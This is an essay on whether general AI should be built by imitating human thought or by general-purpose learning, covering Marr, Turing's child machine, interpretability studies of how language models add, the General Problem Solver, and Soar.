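# Hard AI and General-Purpose Learning: Should Thinking Machines Be Built by Imitating People?

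## The two strategies and what each one copies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Some researchers want a machine that does one such task. Others want general intelligence, or competence across the range of tasks that people can do, and they have pursued it by two strategies since the 1950s. One is to find out how people think and build a machine that thinks the same way. The other is to build a general-purpose learning method, give it plenty of examples or practice, and accept whatever way of thinking results.

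The two strategies differ even on a sum as small as 36 + 59. A designer who imitates people would study how people arrive at 95 and program those steps. A designer who relies on learning would show a program many sums with their answers until it got new ones right. Engineers who make pocket calculators use neither strategy, because they want correct sums and will use any circuit that produces them.

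### Names for the strategies

Chris Huyck, Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Middlesex University in London, calls the imitation of people "hard AI", a term he used in the title of his inaugural lecture (listed on *Chris's Research Page*). His lecture slide *Hard AI vs. Soft AI* defines hard AI as "doing it the way people do" and soft AI as "doing anything that works". A companion slide, *Soft AI vs. Hard AI*, gives Google search as an example of soft AI because it does not work the way people do, and ACT-R as an example of hard AI because, in Huyck's view, it does. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that psychologists propose as a theory of the human mind and run as a program.

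Huyck objects that soft AI's solutions are brittle and do not extend to other problems. He bets that following the human model is the best way to "real AI". He doubts that big data will produce it, but does not rule it out. He admits that nobody knows how human intelligence works, but argues that finding out would both advance psychology and lead to better machines.

Soft AI on this definition includes both the calculator, which can do nothing but arithmetic, and any learning method that its designers hope to use on every problem. It is fair to call the calculator brittle, but only experiments can settle whether a method built to carry over to new problems is brittle too. That kind of soft AI therefore needs its own name, general-purpose learning. People sometimes call it "general AI" when they contrast it with hard AI, but that phrase usually names the goal, as it does in *Neuroscience-Inspired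 Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). Followers of both strategies want general AI in that sense.

"Hard AI" is a rare term, and it has other uses. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues use "hard AI problems" to mean problems that AI has not yet solved. They proposed using such problems for computer security. If people can pass a test that current programs cannot, anyone who writes a program to pass it has solved an open problem in AI.

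"Strong AI" is a different idea from hard AI, despite the similar name. The philosopher John Searle gave that name, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), to the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. To argue against this claim, he imagined himself locked in a room with a set of English rules for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. He follows the rules so well that readers outside take his written answers for a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either, just like an adding machine.

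Someone who follows hard AI can agree with all of that. If a machine worked out 36 + 59 exactly as a child does, hard AI would have succeeded at addition, whether or not the machine understood what 95 meant. The two ideas overlap only where Searle discusses explanation. Hard AI needs its programs to be at least roughly true accounts of how people solve problems. Searle, writing about programs that answered questions about short stories, conceded that they might be part of the truth but saw no reason to believe they were.

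### Behaviour, cognition and brain

A designer imitating people can copy their behaviour, their cognition (the steps by which they think), or their brains. The neuroscientist David Marr made a related division for information-processing machines in general, and explained it with a supermarket cash register.

Marr (1982) describes a cash register at three levels. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds because addition fits our sense of a fair bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Those four conditions define addition completely. The second level is the representation and the algorithm, or how the machine writes numbers and what steps it takes. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and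 carry. The bottom level is the hardware, which might be gears or transistors. Marr points out that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register on completely different hardware.

Marr held that these levels constrain one another only loosely. A designer can therefore copy people at one level and ignore them at the others. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes a pure case of copied behaviour. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. One program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on this test, would sometimes mistype a word and then backspace over it at human typing speed. People do this because their fingers slip, but the program had no fingers. A calculator designed the same way would pause before answering and occasionally give a wrong answer.

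Copying cognition is the core of hard AI. The classic attempt is the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, written to think like a student working on logic problems. Hassabis and colleagues also aim at this level, though less strictly. They want the brain's algorithms, architectures and representations, roughly Marr's top two levels, and they treat biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. They contrast this with the Blue Brain Project, which tries to reproduce the details of neural circuits. Steve Furber, who led the construction of the brain-inspired computer SpiNNaker, argued for working at the level of brain tissue in BCS's *2015 Lovelace Lecture* (2015). He reasoned that since nobody yet understands natural intelligence, AI should return to its source, the human brain. Huyck writes in Middlesex University's *Real Artificial Intelligence* that he, too, wants to follow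 people neurally as well as psychologically. Both see the tissue as a route to cognition and hope that brain-like parts will produce human-like steps of thought.

Every correct method gives 95, so a right answer doesn't show which steps a person or a machine took. Marr proposed pushing the system until it fails, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Someone who adds by columns and forgets to carry will answer 85, while someone who estimates will be off by one or two. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio applied this kind of reasoning to their own work on depth vision. Evidence from human perception convinced them that the brain uses a different algorithm from their first one, although both compute the same thing.

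### Human thought and expert knowledge

A program can contain a great deal of human knowledge without imitating human thought. Addition shows the difference. Elementary schools usually teach children to add single-digit numbers, such as 4 and 7, by starting at one number and counting up by the other. Lund notes that if people did this, the time they took would grow with the size of the numbers. Children's times fit that prediction, but adults' times look much more like those of someone recalling the answer from memory.

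A designer who asked a teacher how to add, and wrote the counting rule into a program, would get correct sums but a wrong model of how adults add. To imitate adults, the designer has to measure them, and the measurements can point to steps that no teacher would mention. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues proposed that people store 4 + 2 and 2 + 4 as a single fact, indexed by the larger and the smaller number. In their model, a person must first decide which number is larger, then retrieve the answer, then say it. They gave the same subjects three tasks to assess what each stage contributes. If the model is right, an engineer following hard AI would have to include the comparison, while one who only wanted correct sums would have no reason to.

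The same gap exists in larger programs. An expert system is a program that stores rules taken from specialists, such as rules for diagnosing a disease. These rules are built-in knowledge, meaning facts, rules or structure that designers put into a system instead of having it learn them. They record what experts believe about their subject, which may be a poor description of how experts think while working. An expert system's failure therefore does not show that imitating human thought fails, because the designers may not have tried to imitate it.

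Hayes and Ford report that both users and academics called expert systems brittle, meaning they worked only in their intended domain. Huyck also calls them brittle, but Hayes and Ford did not think this was much of a criticism. Hardly anyone blames other machines for doing only their intended task. The disagreement is about the goal, because brittleness matters a great deal to someone who wants general intelligence but very little to someone who wants help with a tax return.

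### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing described an early version of general-purpose learning in the same paper that introduced his test. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. He wanted a faster method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's.

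Turing imagined the child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could think of a remedy.

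Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, signals that make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. This is now called reinforcement learning. Turing saw that such signals carry very little information. The sum of two numbers below 100 can take 199 values, so a pupil whose teacher only answers "right" or "wrong" might need nearly 200 guesses to find 36 + 59, when a single sentence could have given the answer. He therefore also wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders and state facts.

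Turing also thought of learning as a search, in which the machine goes through many possible forms of behaviour until it finds one that satisfies the teacher. He recommended some randomness, since a systematic search can get stuck in a long stretch that contains no solutions.

Much of today's machine learning uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts those weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs match the examples better or earn more reward.

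Examples alone never determine how a learner should handle a new case. Suppose a program has seen every sum of two numbers below 100 except 36 + 59. A table with one blank entry, the general rule of addition, and a rule that differs from addition only in this case all fit what it has seen. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these over the others is its inductive bias. Every learner has some, and designers influence it through the structure they choose. Turing's notebook with "little mechanism" was a bet that a little built-in structure would be enough, but he left the alternative open and described a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in.

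His proposal does not fit neatly on either side of the later divide. He aimed to reproduce human behaviour and modelled the process on a human childhood, but he chose not to copy the way an adult thinks. He accepted that the teacher would therefore often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil.

### How trained networks add

Researchers have since looked inside language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, to see how they add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Nobody had programmed a method of arithmetic into it. The researchers found two paths working in parallel, one that estimated the answer and one that determined its last digit exactly. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Anthropic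 suggests that the model learned this explanation from human writing but had to find a working method for itself.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The representation is built from nine quantities: *a*, plus cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for each period T. To add 36 and 59, the models in effect turn the circles. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at 6, and turning it nine places for 59 ends at 5, the last digit of 95. The circle that repeats every 100 numbers gives 95 directly.

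A network can contain a pattern without using it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this one. They gave GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, a sum with the wrong first number. Then they replaced its internal record of that number with the record for the right one and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. The rise was at most 8.34 with the genuine record, 7.21 with only the nine-part approximation, and 3.09 with an ordinary polynomial with as many terms. This is good evidence that the circles contribute to addition, although the fit was weaker on some other tasks, and Nikankin and colleagues had earlier concluded that such models rely on a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. The models also made mistakes. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 and Llama3.1-8B 98.0.

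None of this looks like school arithmetic. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) goes further and classes Claude's mixture of memorised facts and estimates as distinct from human methods in general. That may be too broad, since adults also seem to retrieve small sums from memory. Claude's method differs clearly from the one people are taught, but much less clearly from what they do in their heads.

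### The existence-proof argument

The best-known argument for copying people starts from the fact that people exist. Hassabis and colleagues supply its first two premises, and the third is the step that connects them to the conclusion:

1. The space of possible designs is vast, and very few of them would have general intelligence.
2. The human brain is the only proof we have that such an intelligence is possible.
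3. When working designs are rare, it is better to search near one that works than to search blindly.

Therefore, anyone who wants general intelligence should study people and copy what they find.

The existence of people shows that a physical system can have general intelligence. It doesn't show whether other designs could have it too, or whether some of those would be easier to build. The second premise is also about what researchers knew in 2017, and later language models have cast more doubt on it than on any other part of the argument.

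A greater difficulty is that "near" has no clear meaning until someone knows which features of people matter. People have bodies, childhoods, small working memories and, perhaps, a habit of checking which number is larger before they add. Some of these may be essential to intelligence and others may be accidents of biology. Huyck's admission that nobody knows how people do it is most damaging here, because a builder cannot search near a design that nobody can describe.

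Partial knowledge of the brain has still been useful, and Hassabis and colleagues give several examples. Neural networks began in the 1940s as models of nerve cells. Image-recognition networks took several of their operations from recordings of cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the change between one prediction and the next, grew out of experiments on conditioning in animals. They add a more modest use for neuroscience: if an algorithm performs poorly but turns out to be central to the brain, it probably deserves more effort.

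These cases support looking at brains, but their support for hard AI is rather weak, because in every one the borrowed part went into a method of learning and nobody copied the steps by which an adult solves a problem. People are as much an existence proof of learning as of anything else, since every competent adult began as a child who could not add 36 and 59. Turing could have used the same three premises to defend his child machine. The argument favours hard AI only if one has already decided that the finished adult is worth copying.

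Dix (2016), in *Human-Like Computing and Human–Computer Interaction*, gives two reasons to build human-like machines: people are a good model to emulate, and machines have to interact with people. The second reason would still hold even if a design very unlike a person proved more capable.

### The aeroplane argument

Hayes and Ford gave the standard reply, which compares thinking with flight. In premises it runs roughly as follows:

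1. For centuries people who wanted to fly tried to copy birds, the only large flyers they could study, and made little progress.
2. Progress came quickly once engineers gave up imitation, set themselves functional goals such as lift and stability, and met those goals by any available means.
3. Thinking is like flying in that its general principles hold for machines as well as for animals.

Therefore, AI should look for those principles and stop trying to reproduce people.

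The Wright brothers solved the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, pitch and yaw one at a time, using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins that no bird has. Even the airfoil, the wing shape that nearly all birds depend on, came from experiments with artificial flyers. Engineers could not have got the idea from a real wing, which is too complex and flexible, but once they had the theory they could see an airfoil in a gull. Marr made a similar point about neuroscience when he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

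Hayes and Ford concede that when almost nothing was known about flight, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to learn which parts mattered. Most early gliders, including Otto Lilienthal's, borrowed from bird anatomy, and aeronautical engineers still look to birds for ideas. A single aeroplane is enough to show that copying is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that copying is useless, especially at an early stage. The argument's weight in AI therefore depends on how far the field has advanced. The theory of addition is complete. Marr's four conditions define it exactly, so an engineer can build an adding machine without studying how children add. Nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence. Hayes and Ford expected computer science to play the part of aerodynamics, but their paper doesn't supply such a theory.

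They were also arguing against something different, the imitation of people as a goal for AI, and they were content with specialised machines, which they cheerfully called "useful idiot savants". They accepted that an aeroplane will probably never land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea, and an airline doesn't need it to. But someone who wants general intelligence needs a machine that can do the equivalent of those things too, so the success of aeroplanes is much less encouraging.

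The aeroplane is a poor analogy for general-purpose learning, though people often cite it in favour of that strategy. The Wright brothers worked from an understanding of the separate problems of flight. A designer who trains a network may have no such understanding of the task, before or after training. Kantamneni and Tegmark had to examine the inner workings of models that could already add to find out how they did it.

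## The General Problem Solver: a program written to think like a student

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh studied how students solved problems in logic. They then wrote a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to solve the same problems by the same steps. Researchers who look inside a trained network do the reverse, starting with a machine that works and trying to find out how.

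### The Logic Theorist

GPS grew out of the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon described in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956). It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a test in which the program was given the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order and could reuse each theorem it proved. It proved 38, about half in less than a minute each.

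They estimated that an exhaustive search through all possible proofs would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The program avoided this by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success. The estimate applies only to one exhaustive algorithm of their own, so another method equally unlike a person's might still have been fast.

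Newell and colleagues also thought the program responded to hints as people do. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, but failed without them. With just one earlier theorem, it found a longer proof in fifteen minutes. This is weak evidence of human-like thought, because earlier results would help almost any program that can use them.

Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that they had not fitted the Logic Theorist to human data. They had built it to prove theorems, though they firmly believed that a practicable program would have to use many of the processes people use. In a conference paper printed in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959), they added that its heuristics came largely from their own introspection and were closely tied to logic. They tried to correct these faults with GPS, which they began in 1957. They asked college sophomores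 to think aloud while solving logic problems, and wrote the new program to match what the students said and wrote down.

In a 1961 paper on GPS, Newell and Simon wrote that the program mixed two projects that people often distinguish, getting a machine to do what humans do and simulating how humans do it. They mixed the two as thoroughly as possible and said that both gained. Students' methods gave them ideas for the program, and a program that solved the problems showed that their theory of the students could at least work. This put the existence-proof argument into practice. The two projects conflict when a student makes a mistake, because a good simulation should repeat the mistake and a good problem solver should avoid it.

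### Means-ends analysis

The main heuristic in GPS is means-ends analysis, which Newell, Shaw and Simon introduced with the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start, so it needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent needs a telephone to ask for one.

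GPS does the same with expressions and rules:

1. Compare the current expression with the target and pick out the most important difference.
2. Look in a table for a rule that affects this kind of difference.
3. Try to apply the rule. If the expression does not have the form that the rule requires, make that form a new target and go back to step 1.
4. Once the rule has produced a new expression, compare it with the original target and start again.

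Each of these attempts is a goal, and a goal that serves another goal is a subgoal. GPS checks whether a subgoal is worth pursuing before working on it.

One of the problems in the 1959 paper is to transform R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊃ means "if ... then". If R stands for "it is raining", P for "the pump is running" and Q for "the quarry is flooding", the first expression means that it is raining and that, if the pump is not running, the quarry is flooding. The second means that the quarry is flooding or the pump is running, and that it is raining.

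The students and GPS had twelve rules. Three matter here. Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Rule 5 turns A ∨ B into ¬(¬A·¬B), or back again. Rule 6 turns A ⊃ B into ¬A ∨ B, or back again. Two "nots" in a row cancel. GPS reached the answer through sixteen goals:

| Goal | What GPS tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R | The two main parts are in the wrong order |
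| 2 | Remove the difference in order | The table lists rule 1 |
| 3 | Apply rule 1 | The rule needs the form A·B |
| 4 | Match the expression to A·B | It fits, with A = R and B = ¬P ⊃ Q. New expression: (¬P ⊃ Q)·R |
| 5 | Transform (¬P ⊃ Q)·R into (Q ∨ P)·R | The left part has ⊃ where the target has ∨ |
| 6 | Change ⊃ to ∨ in the left part | The table lists rule 5 first |
| 7 | Apply rule 5 to ¬P ⊃ Q | The rule needs the form A ∨ B |
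| 8 | Transform ¬P ⊃ Q into the form A ∨ B | It has ⊃ where the form has ∨ |
| 9 | Change ⊃ to ∨ to suit rule 5 | Rejected as no easier than goal 6. The table lists rule 6 next |
| 10 | Apply rule 6 to ¬P ⊃ Q | The rule needs the form A ⊃ B |
| 11 | Match ¬P ⊃ Q to A ⊃ B | It fits, with A = ¬P and B = Q. New expression: (P ∨ Q)·R |
| 12 | Transform (P ∨ Q)·R into (Q ∨ P)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order |
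| 13 | Remove the difference in order | The table lists rule 1 |
| 14 | Apply rule 1 to P ∨ Q | The rule needs the form A ∨ B |
| 15 | Match P ∨ Q to A ∨ B | It fits, with A = P and B = Q. New expression: (Q ∨ P)·R |
| 16 | Transform (Q ∨ P)·R into (Q ∨ P)·R | The two are identical, so the problem is solved |

GPS deals with the order of the main parts first because its designers ranked differences between whole expressions above differences between their parts. Goals 7 to 9 are a dead end because rule 5, which the table lists as affecting connectives, can only help an expression that already contains "or" or a negated "and". Without the check at goal 9, GPS would have tried to change ⊃ to ∨ in order to use a rule for changing ⊃ to ∨, and might never have stopped.

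A later version of the program avoided the detour. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) traces this version through the same problem, which it solved in ten goals. It compared the connectives of a rule and an expression before setting a goal to apply the rule, and it no longer counted each match as a separate goal. Both versions produced the same two intermediate expressions by different routes. This matters for any comparison with people, because a student's written work might fit both versions equally well.

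### Thinking aloud

Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore needed more than the students' written steps. In protocol analysis, a researcher asks someone to think aloud while solving a problem, transcribes what they say, and compares the transcript, or protocol, with the program's record of its goals. The researcher first works out from the transcript how the person understood the problem.

In *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1988), the psychologist Kurt VanLehn describes giving a nine-year-old girl, whom he calls Cathy, a puzzle about three men who want to cross a river. The men weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds 200 pounds. Cathy talked almost entirely about who would sail, and mentioned only trips within the boat's weight limit. VanLehn concluded that she kept track of which bank each man and the boat were on, and considered only one kind of action, sailing across.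 She may have had a richer picture in mind, but he chose the simplest description that fitted her words, which further experiments could refute.

In their 1961 paper, Newell and Simon compared GPS with a student who was trying to turn (R ⊃ ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q) into ¬(¬Q·P). The student first considered rule 8, which keeps one side of an "and" and drops the other, but rejected it because it would lose either P or Q. GPS tried rule 8 and rejected the results for the same reason. Both then turned to rule 6 to replace ⊃ with ∨ so that another rule would apply.

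GPS and the student differed in two places. The student applied rule 6 to both halves of the expression at once, while GPS could only apply it to one half and then the other. The student then retracted the step, deciding they should have applied the rule only to the left half. GPS could not look back at a step and revise it. It could abandon a goal and try another, but this is a poor model of someone noticing what they should have done.

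The agreement is striking, particularly over the rejected idea, because two solvers can easily reach the same answer but are less likely to try and reject the same idea along the way. However, the comparison covered only one student's work on part of one problem. It was also a weak test of the theory, because Newell and Simon had built GPS from transcripts of students doing this kind of work. To test it properly, they would have had to finish the program first and then use it to predict the steps, including the mistakes, of students they had not yet studied.

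### Whether a matching trace shows a matching process

Even a perfect match would have left an objection that Newell and colleagues had already faced in 1958. They called it the standard argument that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". A program and a student might go through the same visible steps for different reasons. For instance, GPS finds rule 1 by looking it up in a table, while a student might remember using it on the previous problem.

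Newell and colleagues accepted the caution but denied that it was decisive. Their program was a complete set of mechanisms that could solve the problems, whereas the mechanisms in rival psychological theories could not be shown to be enough. They therefore considered the program's success strong evidence for their theory.

That is a fair reason to prefer a theory that works to one too vague to run. It is a much weaker reason when there are two working programs, as there were when GPS solved the same problem in sixteen goals and in ten. The researcher then has to find a difference between the programs and check it against people, much as Marr recommended looking at how different algorithms fail.

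Later researchers did some of this. VanLehn reports that models built on Newell and Simon's theory accounted for what people said, how long they took between steps, and even their eye movements. Timing and eye movements don't depend on the person's own words, so these results make it much harder to argue that the resemblance is superficial, at least for these puzzles.

Newell and colleagues also distinguished thinking aloud from introspection. Thinking aloud while working on a problem is behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and what a researcher may infer from it is a separate question. Someone who explains afterwards how they reached an answer is offering a theory of their own mind. Claude's explanation that it had carried the 1 was such a theory, and it was wrong.

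### What was general about GPS

Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because they had separated its problem-solving methods from the subject matter. The core of GPS contained goals, differences and means-ends analysis, but nothing specific to logic. To apply it to logic, they supplied the form of the expressions, the twelve rules, six kinds of difference, a ranking of those differences, and a table showing which rules affect each difference. To move to another subject, they had to replace most of these.

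In 1959 they showed how GPS could prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals. They also hoped it might manage the common-sense thinking of daily life. Newell's guide describes a more modest program four years later. GPS-2-2 had only two finished subjects, logic and a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Trigonometry had only been worked through by hand.

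Newell explained what it would take to add trigonometry. A programmer would need to write new routines for reading and printing formulas, list the identities, build a new table of connections, and find a way to represent fractions. The operation that simplifies expressions had run to about 200 instructions in an earlier version. He wrote that this was a subject "almost guaranteed to be easy" because it was so similar to logic, and that chess or a different sort of puzzle would be much harder to fit to the program's way of working. (Their own chess program did not rely on breaking goals into easier subgoals.)

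In *GPS*, a book-length study of the program's generality, Ernst and Newell (1969) applied it to a wider range of tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, symbolic integration and sentence parsing. But they still had to specify each task by hand, using their own understanding of it. This seriously qualifies the program's generality, because the specification can contain much of the solution. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel pointed out that the way a problem is formulated affects how efficiently a program can solve it, and wanted machines to choose the formulation themselves.

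GPS therefore had a general search method, but it did not learn its subjects as Turing's child machine was supposed to. Newell, Shaw and Simon noted that a program could easily work out the table of connections from the rules, and that GPS ought to discover heuristics such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines" for itself. Until it could, people had to build in more knowledge for each new subject.

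### Why larger problems defeated it

The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of a solution. If three rules apply at every step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Means-ends analysis discards most of them, but it considers only one step at a time, and a rule that removes the current difference may not lead to a solution. The printed examples make the search look easier than it was because they concentrate on the correct path and leave out much of the trial and error, as Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged in Computers and Automation.

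Memory was also limited. GPS-2-2 had at most 16,000 words of working space, and each goal took up 100 to 150 words. Between 100 and 160 goals would have filled that space, even with nothing else stored there. The program never erased a goal, so it had to move old ones to auxiliary storage when space ran out.

Newell, Shaw and Simon's remedy was planning, in which GPS first solves a simplified version of the problem. They demonstrated it on the problem that the student in the 1961 paper attempted. If one ignores the order of the letters and the symbols between them, (R ⊃ ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q) becomes (PR)(QR), and the target becomes (PQ). A short plan then appears: take out each half with rule 8, then use rule 12, which chains two "if ... then" statements together, to remove R. GPS filled in the details:

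- Rule 8 gives R ⊃ ¬P and, separately, ¬R ⊃ Q.
- Rule 2, which reverses an "if ... then" and negates both sides, turns the second into ¬Q ⊃ R.
- Rule 12 combines ¬Q ⊃ R and R ⊃ ¬P into ¬Q ⊃ ¬P.
- Rule 6 turns this into Q ∨ ¬P, and rule 5 turns that into ¬(¬Q·P).

The student had given up rule 8 because using it once would lose a letter, but this proof uses it twice and loses nothing. Planning can greatly reduce a search by replacing one long problem with several short ones. It can also waste time, because the simplified problem may have solutions that the real one lacks. GPS had to abandon its first plan here because it solved only the simplified problem.

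VanLehn describes the hypothesis that experts hardly search at all, because they recognise a familiar type of problem and recall how to solve it. Newell and Simon's theory worked best on puzzles whose instructions contain everything the solver needs. According to VanLehn, nobody in 1988 had modelled experts in subjects such as physics or medicine in comparable detail. Some programs could solve problems in these subjects, but often by large searches that experts do not seem to make.

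VanLehn thought the best theory of an expert would be a theory of how the expert learned. In their early work, Newell and Simon deliberately assumed that people learn little or nothing while solving a problem, which made their theory much easier to build. As a result, GPS imitated a beginner who never improved. Newell later helped build Soar, a cognitive architecture that does learn from its own problem solving.

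This is the most important limit of GPS for someone who wants general intelligence. Copying the steps one person took on one afternoon leaves out most of what makes people good at solving problems. This doesn't show that hard AI was mistaken, because a faithful imitation of people would have to include their learning and knowledge.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, drew a much broader claim from two decades of such programs. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that arranges symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. An expression stands for an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression can also stand for a process the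 system can carry out. In GPS, for example, the name of rule 6 stands for a rule that the program can look up and apply.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to have general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

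Newell and Simon treated the hypothesis as empirical. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing list of tasks that symbolic programs could do. For necessity, they cited the success of programs like GPS as models of people. They added that no rival theory was specified precisely enough to compete, but that argument depended on the weakness of the rival theories. The evidence for sufficiency was also limited, because general intelligence involves much more than a list of separate tasks.

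Necessity is also easier to test than sufficiency. When a symbolic program fails, a defender of sufficiency can always reply that a larger or better organised one would succeed. A single counterexample would disprove necessity, and a neural network with general intelligence is the obvious candidate. Whether it would count depends on what a symbol is. If every number inside a network is a symbol, the hypothesis means little more than that intelligence can run on a computer. If symbols must stand for recognisable things, as R and ⊃ do in GPS, the hypothesis is much bolder, and networks that add by turning circles are already hard to describe in its terms.

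The hypothesis is easy to confuse with hard AI because Newell and Simon held both views. But a symbol system could solve problems by steps that no person takes, so someone can accept the hypothesis and reject hard AI. It is also possible to accept hard AI without accepting the hypothesis. Huyck wants to build machines that think as people do, but in his lecture notes on *The General Problem Solver* he discusses the view that symbol processing makes people smart and isn't sure it is right.

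## Soar and ACT-R: whole theories of the mind run as programs

GPS modelled one kind of problem solving, and most psychologists of the time studied even narrower topics. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) listed 59 effects they had found, such as people's good memory for the last items on a list, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works on one thing at a time or several. He admired the experiments but doubted that even thirty more years of them and another 300 excellent papers would produce a theory of the mind.

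One of his examples was the puzzle of why people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had studied this for eighteen years and written hundreds of papers about it, and a new article had just offered another explanation.

Newell blamed the freedom people have to do the same task in different ways. A psychologist can explain any experimental result by proposing that people used a method nobody had thought of before. To limit these explanations, a theory has to specify the mind's control structure, the fixed machinery that determines which mental step comes next. The theory then rules out some methods and predicts how long the others should take. GPS had lacked this constraint too, so the theory behind it gave no reason to prefer one version of the program to the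 other.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models that perform a whole experimental task, study one complex activity such as chess until their theory covered all of it, or write a single program that did many different tasks. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he argued that one set of assumptions should cover all of cognition, which in practice means a cognitive architecture.

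Simon, unlike Newell, preferred separate programs, or "microtheories", each covering a limited part of thought, as the researcher Antonio Lieto pointed out (cited in WordDisk's *Unified theory of cognition*). Small models are easier to correct, because a wrong prediction points to one of a few assumptions. But they are also easier to patch after a failed prediction, since a change made to fit one task cannot spoil the fit to another. Newell wanted a theory in which a change made for one task could spoil the fit to others.

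### How Soar makes a decision

Newell worked towards his unified theory with Soar, which he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s. They also wanted Soar to be a capable system. *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) assessed it as a basis for general intelligence, using column subtraction as an example.

Soar's skills consist of production rules, which have the form "if the situation is like this, then do that". Its working memory holds the current situation and goals. An operator is anything that Soar can choose to do, from moving a robot to adding two numbers. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the cycle by which Soar chooses. Suppose a robot in a hallway has to get to the kitchen, and the hallway has doors to a study and a dining room:

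1. Soar adds what the robot perceives to working memory, which already contains the goal and a map of the house.
2. All the rules that match working memory fire together. They propose two operators, "go to the study" and "go to the dining room". Other rules could add preferences between the two, but this robot has none that apply.
3. A fixed procedure looks at the preferences. It finds nothing to choose between the operators, so Soar reaches an impasse.
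4. Soar creates a subgoal, which Laird calls a substate, to break the tie. It runs the same cycle there to imagine each move, and finds that only the dining room has a door to the kitchen. The result is a preference for the dining room.
5. Soar traces this result back to the facts it depended on. It stores them as the "if" part of a new rule, with the preference as the "then" part. This is chunking.
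6. The preference resolves the impasse, and the robot goes to the dining room.

The next time the robot faces this choice, the new rule fires in step 2 and no impasse occurs. Slow, deliberate reasoning has become automatic, much as it does when a person practises.

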